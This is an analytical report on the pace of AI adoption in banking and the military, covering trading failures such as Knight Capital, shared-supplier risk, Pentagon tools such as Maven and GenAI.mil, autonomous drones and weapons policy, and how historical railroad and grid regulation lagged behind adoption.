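This could happen without any of the programs involved malfunctioning. The causes are still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing huge orders that day and canceling them before anyone could accept them. He pleaded guilty the next year to manipulating the market, but economists disagree about how much his orders mattered.

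### The Knight Capital loss of August 2012

In July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American stocks, was preparing its order-routing software for a new New York Stock Exchange program. Its engineers reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

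On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but no one acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. The eighth server then ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked whether an order was complete. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

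In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within a week, and it merged with a rival the next year.

### The rules that followed

| Rule | What it does | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pauses | Stop trading in a stock for five minutes after a 10 percent move within five minutes | June 10, 2010 | June 2010 |
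| Market access rule | Requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange | November 3, 2010 | July 14, 2011 |
| Ban on "stub quotes" | Bars placeholder offers such as one cent or $100,000 | November 8, 2010 | December 6, 2010 |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | Prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent price | May 31, 2012 | From April 8, 2013 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Gives regulators one record of orders across markets | July 11, 2012 | Reporting from June 2020 |
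| Regulation SCI | Requires exchanges and similar bodies to test their systems and report failures | November 19, 2014 | November 3, 2015 |

The single-stock pauses took only five weeks to introduce, partly because the futures exchange's five-second pause had just worked. The market access rule was already in force when Knight failed, and in October 2013 the SEC fined the company $12 million in the first case under it. The rule alone was not enough, because the SEC did not find out how poor Knight's checks were until after the company had lost the money.

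These rules also suit AI, because a price band or a limit on a broker's orders works the same way whether a fixed algorithm or a learned model produced the order. Exchanges already have some protection against autonomous AI traders, but similar automatic limits are less developed for lending and for moving deposits. Deposits can leave a bank quickly even without AI. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, and the bank failed the next day. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that autonomous programs could speed up such withdrawals even if each one works as intended.

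### What slows adoption

Banks have to validate their models before relying on them. In April 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance calling for people independent of a model's developers to test its assumptions, data and results. Britain's bank regulator has applied similar principles since May 2024. Validators can do this fairly easily for a model built in-house, but a language model's vendor may not disclose how it works and may update it at any time. In the 2026 British survey, 54 percent of firms had difficulty applying these principles to vendors' models. Only 24 percent reported deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77 percent for their own.

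Liability is also unsettled. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong person, the customer, the bank and the agent's maker could all blame one another. The Cambridge survey found that 38 percent of regulators would hold the regulated financial firm mainly responsible, but only 18 percent of industry respondents agreed. The FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). Technology companies whose agents arrange loans, payments or investments may need to follow financial regulation themselves, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Clearer rules could slow some products and make banks more willing to accept others.

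Many large banks still keep accounts on core systems that are decades old. In the Cambridge survey, 49 percent of traditional institutions called data availability and quality a problem, compared with 34 percent of fintechs, newer companies that sell financial services mainly through software. As with a utility's control platform, an AI can easily read a copy of the data, but it has to connect to the old system itself to change account balances.

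### What speeds it up

Forty-seven percent of fintechs report advanced AI adoption, compared with 30 percent of traditional institutions. A bank that turns down good borrowers or takes two days to answer can lose customers to fintechs, while a utility's customers usually cannot switch. Governments also want faster adoption. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls for moving from isolated pilots to AI across the whole sector.

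Financial firms rarely have to build their own AI models. In the Cambridge survey, 63 percent ran internal workflows on an outside company's model, and 53 percent spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. A supplier can deliver an improved model to all its customers in a day, so a feature that lets software act on its own could reach many banks in one update, if they have already connected the software to their accounts and choose to turn the feature on.

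### Why shared suppliers make risk grow faster than adoption

Banks have adopted AI this quickly in large part by relying on the same few suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 76 percent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, and the three largest cloud companies served more than 80 percent of them. In Britain, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the most important AI systems in 2026, up from 35 percent in 2024. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

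Suppose ten banks each use an AI system that fails on one day in a thousand. If the systems fail independently, all ten fail on the same day about once in 10³⁰ days. If all ten depend on one supplier whose failure stops them all, they fail together about once every three years. Adoption is 100 percent in both cases, so the adoption rate does not reflect the difference in risk.

A shared AI technology could expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to ECB research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a failed model could stop fraud checks at one bank and loan decisions at another. Counting each use separately would miss this shared risk.

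In markets, the danger can grow even without a failure. Let F be the share of money in a market that follows programs built on the same model, and suppose bad news makes them all sell at once. They need buyers among the rest, so the selling for each dollar of possible buying is:

F / (1 − F)

If AI programs all sold at once, the pressure on other investors would depend on the ratio of the money the programs control to the money everyone else controls, F/(1 − F), where F is the programs' share. The ratio is 0.11 when the programs control 10 percent of the money, 1 at 50 percent and 4 at 80 percent. If F follows a logistic curve, the ratio grows exponentially, so the pressure keeps accelerating after the midpoint, when adoption has begun to slow. This is an upper bound, because real programs would not all react alike and bargain hunters might bring in new money. The Bank of England and the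 Bank for International Settlements are studying the question in Project Logos, which uses AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

UK regulators have started to oversee suppliers directly, under rules that took effect in January 2025 and cover companies the Treasury designates as critical. The first four are cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight was due to begin in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them, although banks may use their models through a cloud company on the list. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with disruption.

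### How fast each level might spread

The dates below count from 2026 and assume that every firm of the kind surveyed eventually adopts. The share for advice comes from the Cambridge survey and includes pilots, and the other shares come from the British survey.

| Depth of integration | Share of firms in 2026 | Diffusion time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office aid | 86% (any AI) | 9–12 years | 90% in 2027 |
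| Advice to staff | 57% (fraud detection) | 9–16 years | 90% in 2030–2033 |
| Action after human approval | 22% (agents needing approval for certain actions) | 9–16 years | 50% in 2029–2031 |
| Action without prior approval | 2% (agents with broad autonomy) | 9–24 years | 10% in 2029–2035, 50% in 2034–2047 |

The nine-year figure is about how long electronic rivals took to displace New York's trading floor, and it also matches the current pace of AI adoption among American firms. The 12-year figure is the pace in the British surveys. The 16-year figure assumes adoption takes a third longer than in those surveys, and the 24-year figure doubles the British figure to allow for validation, liability and old core systems. I left card-fraud models out of the last row because they have acted on their own for decades.

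The dates in the last row are the least certain. If 1% of firms have broadly autonomous agents today, rather than 2%, the dates would be one to four years later. Some of the firms that expect agents to trade or start payments within a year may still require a person's approval. A rule requiring that approval for large payments would lower the ceiling on adoption, and autonomous agents might level off near half the market, as high-frequency trading did.

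Even so, AI that acts alone will probably reach a tenth of financial firms before it reaches a tenth of large utilities, a point estimated to come between 2034 and 2048. Accidents may also do less to stop it in finance than in utilities. After the Flash Crash, regulators limited automated trading but did not return trading to the exchange floor, and high-frequency programs still accounted for about half of American stock trading two years later.

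## AI in defense

Armed forces, like banks, have for decades let machines act alone where people are too slow. Since 1980 the U.S. Navy has protected ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at an incoming missile without an order to fire. It follows fixed rules and fires at fast objects heading for the ship. Armed forces now use machine-learning models for much more varied work, from writing memos to finding targets on land, where a mistake can kill civilians.

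### Office assistants

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025. Harper (2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it and about 500,000 use generative AI almost every day. Nearly all of this use appears to be for office work, such as drafting reports to Congress, which officials have encouraged (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

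Published counts of GenAI.mil users disagree. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gives 1.5 million daily users in June, three times the number of near-daily users that an official gave in September. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports more users in a week than the 1.7 million who had supposedly ever used the portal. The 1.7 million was probably out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number in early July.

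Even so, the spread was very fast. Growth from 80,000 to 1.7 million users, out of a possible 3 million, implies a diffusion time of 8 to 20 months. The range depends on whether the 80,000 dates from the portal's launch or from January 2025, when the Trump administration took office. But a single employer gave everyone free access to software that runs on computers they already had, so the figure doesn't show how fast weapons will change.

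### Intelligence, targeting and planning

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage. The software marks possible targets and helps staff match each one with a weapon, and officers decide whether to strike. Marking a target counts as advice to operators, but if the software also prepares the strike for an officer to confirm, that counts as action after human approval.

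According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The war with Iran began in between. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That total does not show how many targets the software found, how many targets planners had chosen before the war, or how often the software or the planners were wrong.

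Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven could match the targeting output of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, which leaves little time to check a machine's reasoning.

Israel may have gone further in using AI to choose targets. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, people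 still approved each strike, but with very little review of the system's choices.

Maven is also spreading into less dangerous work. Edwards (2026, *Cameron Stanley*) reports that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. Newer planning tools include dozens of apps that technical experts prototyped during the Iran war while working alongside the staff who schedule military transport (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

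### Drones that select and engage targets

Human pilots steer most military drones by radio, watching the drone's video and deciding what to hit. In Ukraine, both sides jam those radio links, often in the last few hundred meters before a target. Engineers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. An expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that terminal guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

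Terminal guidance still counts as action after human approval, because a person has chosen the target. It was also rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 percent of the roughly 2 million drones its factories made that year. In 2025 the drone software company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits, enough for under 1 percent of the 4.5 million small drones that Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other companies make such kits too, and the share has probably risen since.

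Some drones search an area and attack whatever matches their target description. A person launches them, but nobody approves the particular target beforehand. Israel's Harop has attacked radars this way for years by homing on their signals. Such attacks on people or vehicles are much harder to confirm. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody that way.

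### What secrecy hides

The public now knows less about how the Pentagon uses AI than New York's utility regulators know about how a power company does. The Pentagon publishes how many people use its AI, but not how many strikes it carries out at each level of autonomy. It is also exempt from the public inventories of AI uses that civilian agencies must compile. In November 2026 its AI office, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, removed most details of its staff and structure from its website, and spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

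AI spending is also hard to measure. The Pentagon raised Maven's contract ceiling above $1 billion in 2025, but that is only the most it may spend. In its 2026 budget, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that includes many drones and vessels that use little AI.

China discloses less, and outside estimates are incomplete. Georgetown researchers used procurement records from 2020 to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but those records leave out classified contracts. The Chinese military follows American practice closely, and its news site, 中国军网, has published an article on how Maven is driving the U.S. military's transformation (*美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*). The article is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show what Chinese units have in service. Comparisons of who is ahead mostly rest on guesses, often by officials who want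 larger budgets.

### What speeds adoption and what slows it

War speeds adoption because militaries quickly learn what works and delay is dangerous. Maven's users doubled in about eight months. That implies a diffusion time of 3.6 years if 500,000 people could eventually use it, or 4.1 years if all 3 million could. These estimates are rough because they rely on two rounded numbers, and they are probably too short for peacetime because the numbers come from a war.

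Rivalry has a similar effect even without fighting. Neither side can see how well the other's software works, so each has reason to assume it is good. Graham reports that Stanley answered calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

Procurement slows the military's adoption of AI. A new program usually has to enter a budget about two years before the money arrives. Project Maven started in 2017, and in 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up its transfer to a permanent home (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The deputy defense secretary did not order the department to make it a program of record, which has its own lasting place in the budget, until March 2026. The 2023 Replicator program planned to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had delivered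 only hundreds by then.

Security reviews add months even to office software. In June 2026 officials expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Classified work takes even longer, because staff need clearances and the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers. Officials told Harper that a shortage of secure computing was one of their biggest problems.

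Weapons also need testing in conditions that resemble combat, and an enemy will try to change those conditions. A model that recognizes tanks in the desert may fail in snow or when the enemy covers the tanks with logs. Finally, commanders need doctrine, the agreed way of fighting, before they can train thousands of people to use a weapon together.

### Horowitz's theory of who adopts

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to explain why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Two requirements matter in this theory:

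- **Financial intensity** is how much the innovation costs per unit, and whether armed forces can draw on technology that civilian industry already makes.
- **Organizational capital** is an armed force's capacity to change how it works. Horowitz judges it by how much the force spends on experiments, how old the organization is and how narrowly it defines its main task.

A military innovation that needs little money and little organizational change should spread quickly to many countries. One that needs a lot of both, such as the aircraft carrier, should stay with a few rich countries for a long time. If an innovation is cheap but demands a new way of fighting, young organizations can overtake established ones.

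AI fits the last description fairly well, because companies sell the models to everybody but commanders must change who makes which decisions. Ukraine has far less money than the United States, yet it created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, more than two years before Washington announced a command for them. Ukraine was also fighting for survival, so it is unclear how much of its speed came from organizational change and how much from the pressure of war.

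### A test on guided bombs

Guided bombs are a better test because they have a longer record. American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, and in 1972 they used them to bring down North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa bridge after hundreds of earlier attacks had failed. The table gives approximate figures for four later US-led air campaigns.

| Campaign | Year | Guided share of bombs and missiles | Log odds |
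|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War | 1991 | 8% | −2.44 |
| Kosovo | 1999 | 29% | −0.90 |
| Afghanistan | 2001 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Iraq | 2003 | 68% | 0.75 |

A line through the four points has a slope of 0.27 a year, which gives a diffusion time of about 16 years and a midpoint in 2000. The diffusion time does not include the 23 years between the first combat use and the Gulf War.

These shares should be compared with care, because each campaign had different targets and weather. The number of guided weapons rose only from roughly 17,000 in 1991 to 20,000 in 2003. The guided share grew mainly because the total number of weapons fell from about 227,000 to 29,000, as one guided bomb could replace many unguided ones.

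Horowitz's theory explains well which countries adopted guided bombs. Guidance kits were fairly cheap, but using them required modern aircraft, good intelligence and, later, navigation satellites. In Kosovo few European air forces could drop guided bombs in large numbers, and in Libya in 2011 some ran short of them within weeks. Russia relied mostly on unguided bombs in Syria in 2015.

The theory explains timing less well. The U.S. Air Force had the money, and dropping bombs was already its main task, yet it took decades to change. In 1991 only about 230 American aircraft in the Gulf could guide a laser bomb to its target, so the equipment on existing aircraft limited the use of guided bombs. The satellite-guided kit that American forces first used over Kosovo cost roughly $20,000 and worked through cloud. Russia changed much faster once it was fighting a large war. It began fitting cheap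 glide kits to old bombs on a large scale in 2023, and within about a year Ukraine was counting more than 3,000 of these bombs a month.

Old aircraft and tanks that lack suitable sensors and computers will probably limit the use of AI, as older aircraft limited the use of guided bombs in 1991. Small drones last only one flight, so each new one can carry the newest AI model.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

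The United States is now attempting the organizational change that is decisive in Horowitz's theory. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command and would put scattered drone programs under one four-star officer (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army. The battle fits Horowitz's argument because longbows were cheap but archers needed years of practice.

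Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team aims for the command to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. It plans to send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7. The armed services are also due to create career fields for robotics. These may matter more than the headquarters, because officers avoid specialties that offer few chances of promotion. Each service will set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is separately creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

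A new combatant command needs authorization in law. Under the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act in time. Cyber Command, a useful precedent, was ordered by the defense secretary in June 2009 and began operating in May 2010, but became a full combatant command only in 2018. The new command could therefore plausibly have a headquarters with staff and a mission by October 2027, but it is much less likely to have changed how forces fight by then.

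The new command covers unmanned systems, many of which are remotely piloted. If it succeeds, the number of drones will rise quickly, but the share that choose their own targets will also depend on the rules.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which can mean deciding when and where to launch. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

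Senior officials must approve most weapons of this kind twice, before formal development and again before units receive them. They check, among other things, that developers have tested the weapon realistically and that it will stop or ask for help if it can't work within its limits. Defenses that a person supervises, such as the Phalanx, do not need this review. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

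The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence" does not change existing rules, as Vincent notes. But the directive is department policy rather than law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote. Congress has required only that the Pentagon report any change within 30 days.

### The UN talks

International rules are further away. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

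Before the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

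On November 21, governments at the conference agreed to give experts two years to draft rules but left open whether the rules will be binding, The Science Diplomat reported. Accounts differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both Russia and the United States.

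If experts finish in 2028 and governments then adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, countries would still have to ratify it. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers entered into force almost three years after it was adopted. At that pace, the new protocol would probably not bind any country before 2031, and a country that refused to join would remain free to use such weapons.

### The cases for speed and for restraint

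The case for fast adoption starts with reaction time. A crew can't approve each shot when a hundred drones arrive together, and a drone that needs its pilot is useless once its signal is jammed. Supporters add that machines don't panic or tire, and that a more accurate weapon may kill fewer bystanders. A slower military might also lose a war to a faster one, and its careful rules would then protect nobody.

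In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called on governments to act now to keep meaningful human control over force. Since 2021 it has sought bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict. Commanders must judge whether an attack will harm civilians too much, which is difficult if they don't know what the weapon will hit. It is also hard to say who is responsible when the weapon hits the wrong target.

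Human supervision may not be enough to prevent deadly errors by automated weapons. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Opposing autonomous systems could also react to one another before anyone understood what was happening, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. Exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades, but combat has no equivalent safeguard.

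Much of the dispute is about verification. Governments could count missiles in silos, but a software update can let a drone fire without waiting for approval, and an inspector might see no difference. That makes a treaty harder to enforce, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing, which protects a country's own troops. The argument for speed is strongest for defense against missiles and drones, where targets are easy to recognize and delay can be fatal, and weakest for attacks on people, who can surrender or turn out to be civilians.

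### How fast each level might spread

The dates below are for American forces and are counted from 2026. Only the first share comes from a direct count. The share for advice assumes that Maven or something like it could serve 500,000 people, and the last two shares are guesses.

| Depth of integration | Share in 2026 | Diffusion time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office aid | 57% of personnel (have used GenAI.mil) | 2–12 years | 90% in 2027–2031 |
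| Advice to operators | 20% of likely users (Maven) | 4–16 years | 90% in 2029–2039 |
| Action after human approval | 10% of strikes (assumed) | 8–16 years | 50% in 2030–2034 |
| Action without prior approval | 0.5% of strikes (assumed) | 6–24 years | 10% in 2030–2043 |

For office aid, the short estimate is slightly slower than GenAI.mil's growth so far, and the long estimate matches the spread of generative AI among American adults. For advice, the short estimate of four years is based on Maven's wartime pace, and the long estimate of 16 years on the pace of guided bombs. Action after approval should be slower than advice even in the best case, because the software has to connect to weapons as well as screens. Its range therefore starts at twice Maven's time. If only 5 percent of strikes work this way today, the date for that level is one to three years later.

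The last row leaves out defenses such as the Phalanx. Its short time assumes a large war with heavy jamming, in which small disposable drones carry out many of the strikes and senior officials use their power to waive reviews. These assumptions make it shorter than the time for action after approval, which also has to spread through older ships and aircraft. The long time assumes peace, full testing and commanders who prefer to keep a person involved, and is 50 percent longer than guided bombs took. If the true share today is 0.1 percent, the dates move back by two to nine years.

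Both rows for strikes assume that no binding treaty or American law requires humans to choose the targets. Such a treaty or law could keep autonomous attacks on people near zero while autonomous attacks on radars, drones and vehicles still spread. A serious accident could also delay autonomous attacks, but if the country is at war and believes its enemy will not wait, the delay would be shorter than for AI in a power grid.

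## How adoption speed limits the time for oversight

Armed forces at war may adopt a weapon within a few years, while utilities may take decades to let software operate a breaker. In both cases, someone has to find out what can go wrong and then get a rule into force, and both steps take time. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the difficulty with new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). He argued that by the time people can see the harm a technology does, businesses and customers have organized themselves around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

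*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) tested this dilemma against forty years of experience and found it real but often manageable. Collingridge had worried most about nuclear power, which has since killed far fewer people than coal. Pollution rules usually came late and then caught up, as with car exhaust. Parson adds that catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

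Parson lists large power grids, along with airlines and nuclear plants, among the systems that people have managed well. They have competent operators and several layers of protection, and nobody seriously objects to strict controls on them. But Parson also lists AI among technologies so loosely defined that rules tend to miss their target. For an AI program that opens breakers on a grid, the grid's advantages probably matter more, because a regulator can write a rule about who may open a breaker without defining AI.

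### The window as arithmetic

Collingridge gave no timescale, but we can estimate one from the logistic curve. We assume here that a technology's risks become visible when adoption reaches 10 percent of its saturation level, and that change becomes too expensive at 50 percent. Because the curve is symmetrical, the time between these points is half the diffusion time, Δt, which runs from 10 to 90 percent. That would be 15 years for electric motors in factories and four and a half years for AI at the pace at which American firms are adopting it.

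The curve also shows how far adoption will have gone when a rule takes effect. Let L be the rule-making lag, counted from the 10 percent mark, and F the share of the saturation level. At 10 percent the log odds are −ln 9. They rise by ln 81/Δt a year, which equals 2 ln 9/Δt, so after L years:

ln(F / (1 − F)) = −ln 9 + (2L/Δt) ln 9

Solving for F gives:

F = 1 / (1 + 9^(1 − 2L/Δt))

With a lag of five years and a diffusion time of 30 years, the exponent is 2/3 and F is 1/(1 + 9^(2/3)), or about 19 percent. With the same lag, the exponent is zero and F is 50 percent if the diffusion time is 10 years. If the diffusion time is five years, the exponent is −1 and F is 90 percent.

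| Diffusion time | Rule takes 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 39% | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 years | 21% | 50% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 15 years | 17% | 32% | 68% | 97% |
| 30 years | 13% | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| 55 years (US railroads) | 12% | 14% | 20% | 35% |

The result depends only on the ratio of the regulator's lag (L) to the time the technology takes to spread (Δt), so halving the lag helps as much as halving the speed of adoption.

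Rapid adoption also leaves less experience to learn from. The area under the adoption curve up to the 10 percent mark is about 0.024Δt. Suppose 1,000 companies could use a program that fails seriously once in every 100 company-years. If Δt is 30 years, they will have accumulated about 720 company-years of use when adoption reaches 10 percent, enough for about seven serious failures. If Δt is five years, they will have accumulated only about 120, enough for about one. The risk might then still be unnoticed at 10 percent adoption, in which case the rule would come later than the table suggests.

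Noticing the risk earlier lets a rule take effect at much lower adoption. With a ten-year diffusion time and a five-year lag before the rule is in force, noticing the risk at 1 percent adoption means the rule takes effect at 8 percent adoption instead of 50 percent.

### How long railroad, telephone and electricity laws took

American railroads spread slowly, yet Congress let much of the time for oversight pass without regulating them. Railroads had competitors on long routes but often none on short ones, where they charged farmers more. Illinois set up a commission to regulate them in 1871, when the network had reached 17 percent of its estimated final length on Grübler's curve. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, state regulation proved ineffective and sometimes corrupt. In 1886 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law, ruling that only Congress could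 regulate commerce between states.

Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the following February, when the network was at 42 percent on the same curve. The act required reasonable rates and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), but its terms were vague. According to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*, if a railroad refused to obey, the commission had to sue it in federal court. Congress did not give the commission the power to set maximum rates until 1906, when the network was at 77 percent.

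Safety rules for railroads took even longer. Workers stood between freight cars to couple them, and many lost fingers or were killed. Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. In 1889 President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that more than 2,000 railroad employees had died at work in a single year. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and power brakes, but an extension gave the railroads until August 1900 to comply.

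By the time Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, railroads had to refit roughly a million freight cars. The law still worked, which is evidence against the bleakest reading of Collingridge, that a technology can't be controlled once it is widely used. Acting earlier would have been hard because inventors had patented thousands of couplers, and the car builders' association didn't agree on a standard type until 1887. A law passed in 1873 might have required the wrong one, but workers died in each year of waiting.

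| Law | What it did | In force | Spread of the technology by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Act | Required reasonable railroad rates and annual reports | 1887 | 42% of estimated final network |
| Safety Appliance Act | Required automatic couplers and power brakes | Passed 1893, fully in force 1900 | 54% in 1893, 67% in 1900 |
| Mann-Elkins Act | Put interstate telephone service under the ICC | 1910 | About 8 telephones per 100 people |
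| Communications Act | Created a separate federal regulator for telephones and radio | 1934 | 31% of homes |
| Federal Power Act | Put interstate transmission and wholesale power sales under federal regulation | 1935 | About two-thirds of homes |
| Energy Policy Act | Made grid reliability standards binding | Passed 2005, enforced from 2007 | Nearly all homes |

The telephone dates fit the model badly. The ICC was busy with railroads and did little about telephones, so Congress created a new regulator in 1934. Judged by the share of homes with a telephone, the delay from 1910 to 1934 did no harm, since that share was lower in 1934 than in 1920. But AT&T's dominance throughout the period made the industry harder to change than one would expect from the number of telephones.

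In 1927, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of power sold to a utility in another state. Congress filled this gap with the Federal Power Act in 1935, a short delay compared with railroad regulation. States had been regulating local electric companies since 1907, so Congress could build on existing practice.

### From the 2003 blackout to binding standards

Most of these laws dealt with prices and monopoly, but the grid's reliability depended on voluntary cooperation for much longer. After the 1965 Northeast blackout, utilities created NERC's predecessor in 1968 to write reliability criteria, but it had no power to enforce them.

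On August 14, 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators didn't know about the failure for more than an hour, while power lines sagged into trees and shut down one after another. The outages then spread beyond Ohio within minutes. More than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada lost power, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that utilities' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout.

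Congress made reliability standards mandatory in August 2005 (First and Faugust, 2025, *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*). In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed. The approved standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007, three years and ten months after the August 2003 blackout, with fines of up to $1 million a day (ElectricNet, 2007).

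Congress could move that quickly because others had already done much of the work. An expert panel had called for mandatory standards in 1997, and in February 1999 NERC's board approved the text of a law, with broad industry support. Several bills included the text, but none passed until the blackout gave Congress a reason to act. The final law used it almost word for word. Meanwhile, NERC had turned its old policies into 90 measurable standards, which took effect as voluntary standards in April 2005, according to NERC. The lag was nine and a half years, counted from the panel's report.

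### The rules for AI

The European Union has a detailed timetable for regulating AI in critical systems. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its strictest duties, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

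The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The reason given in the law is that technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have applied.

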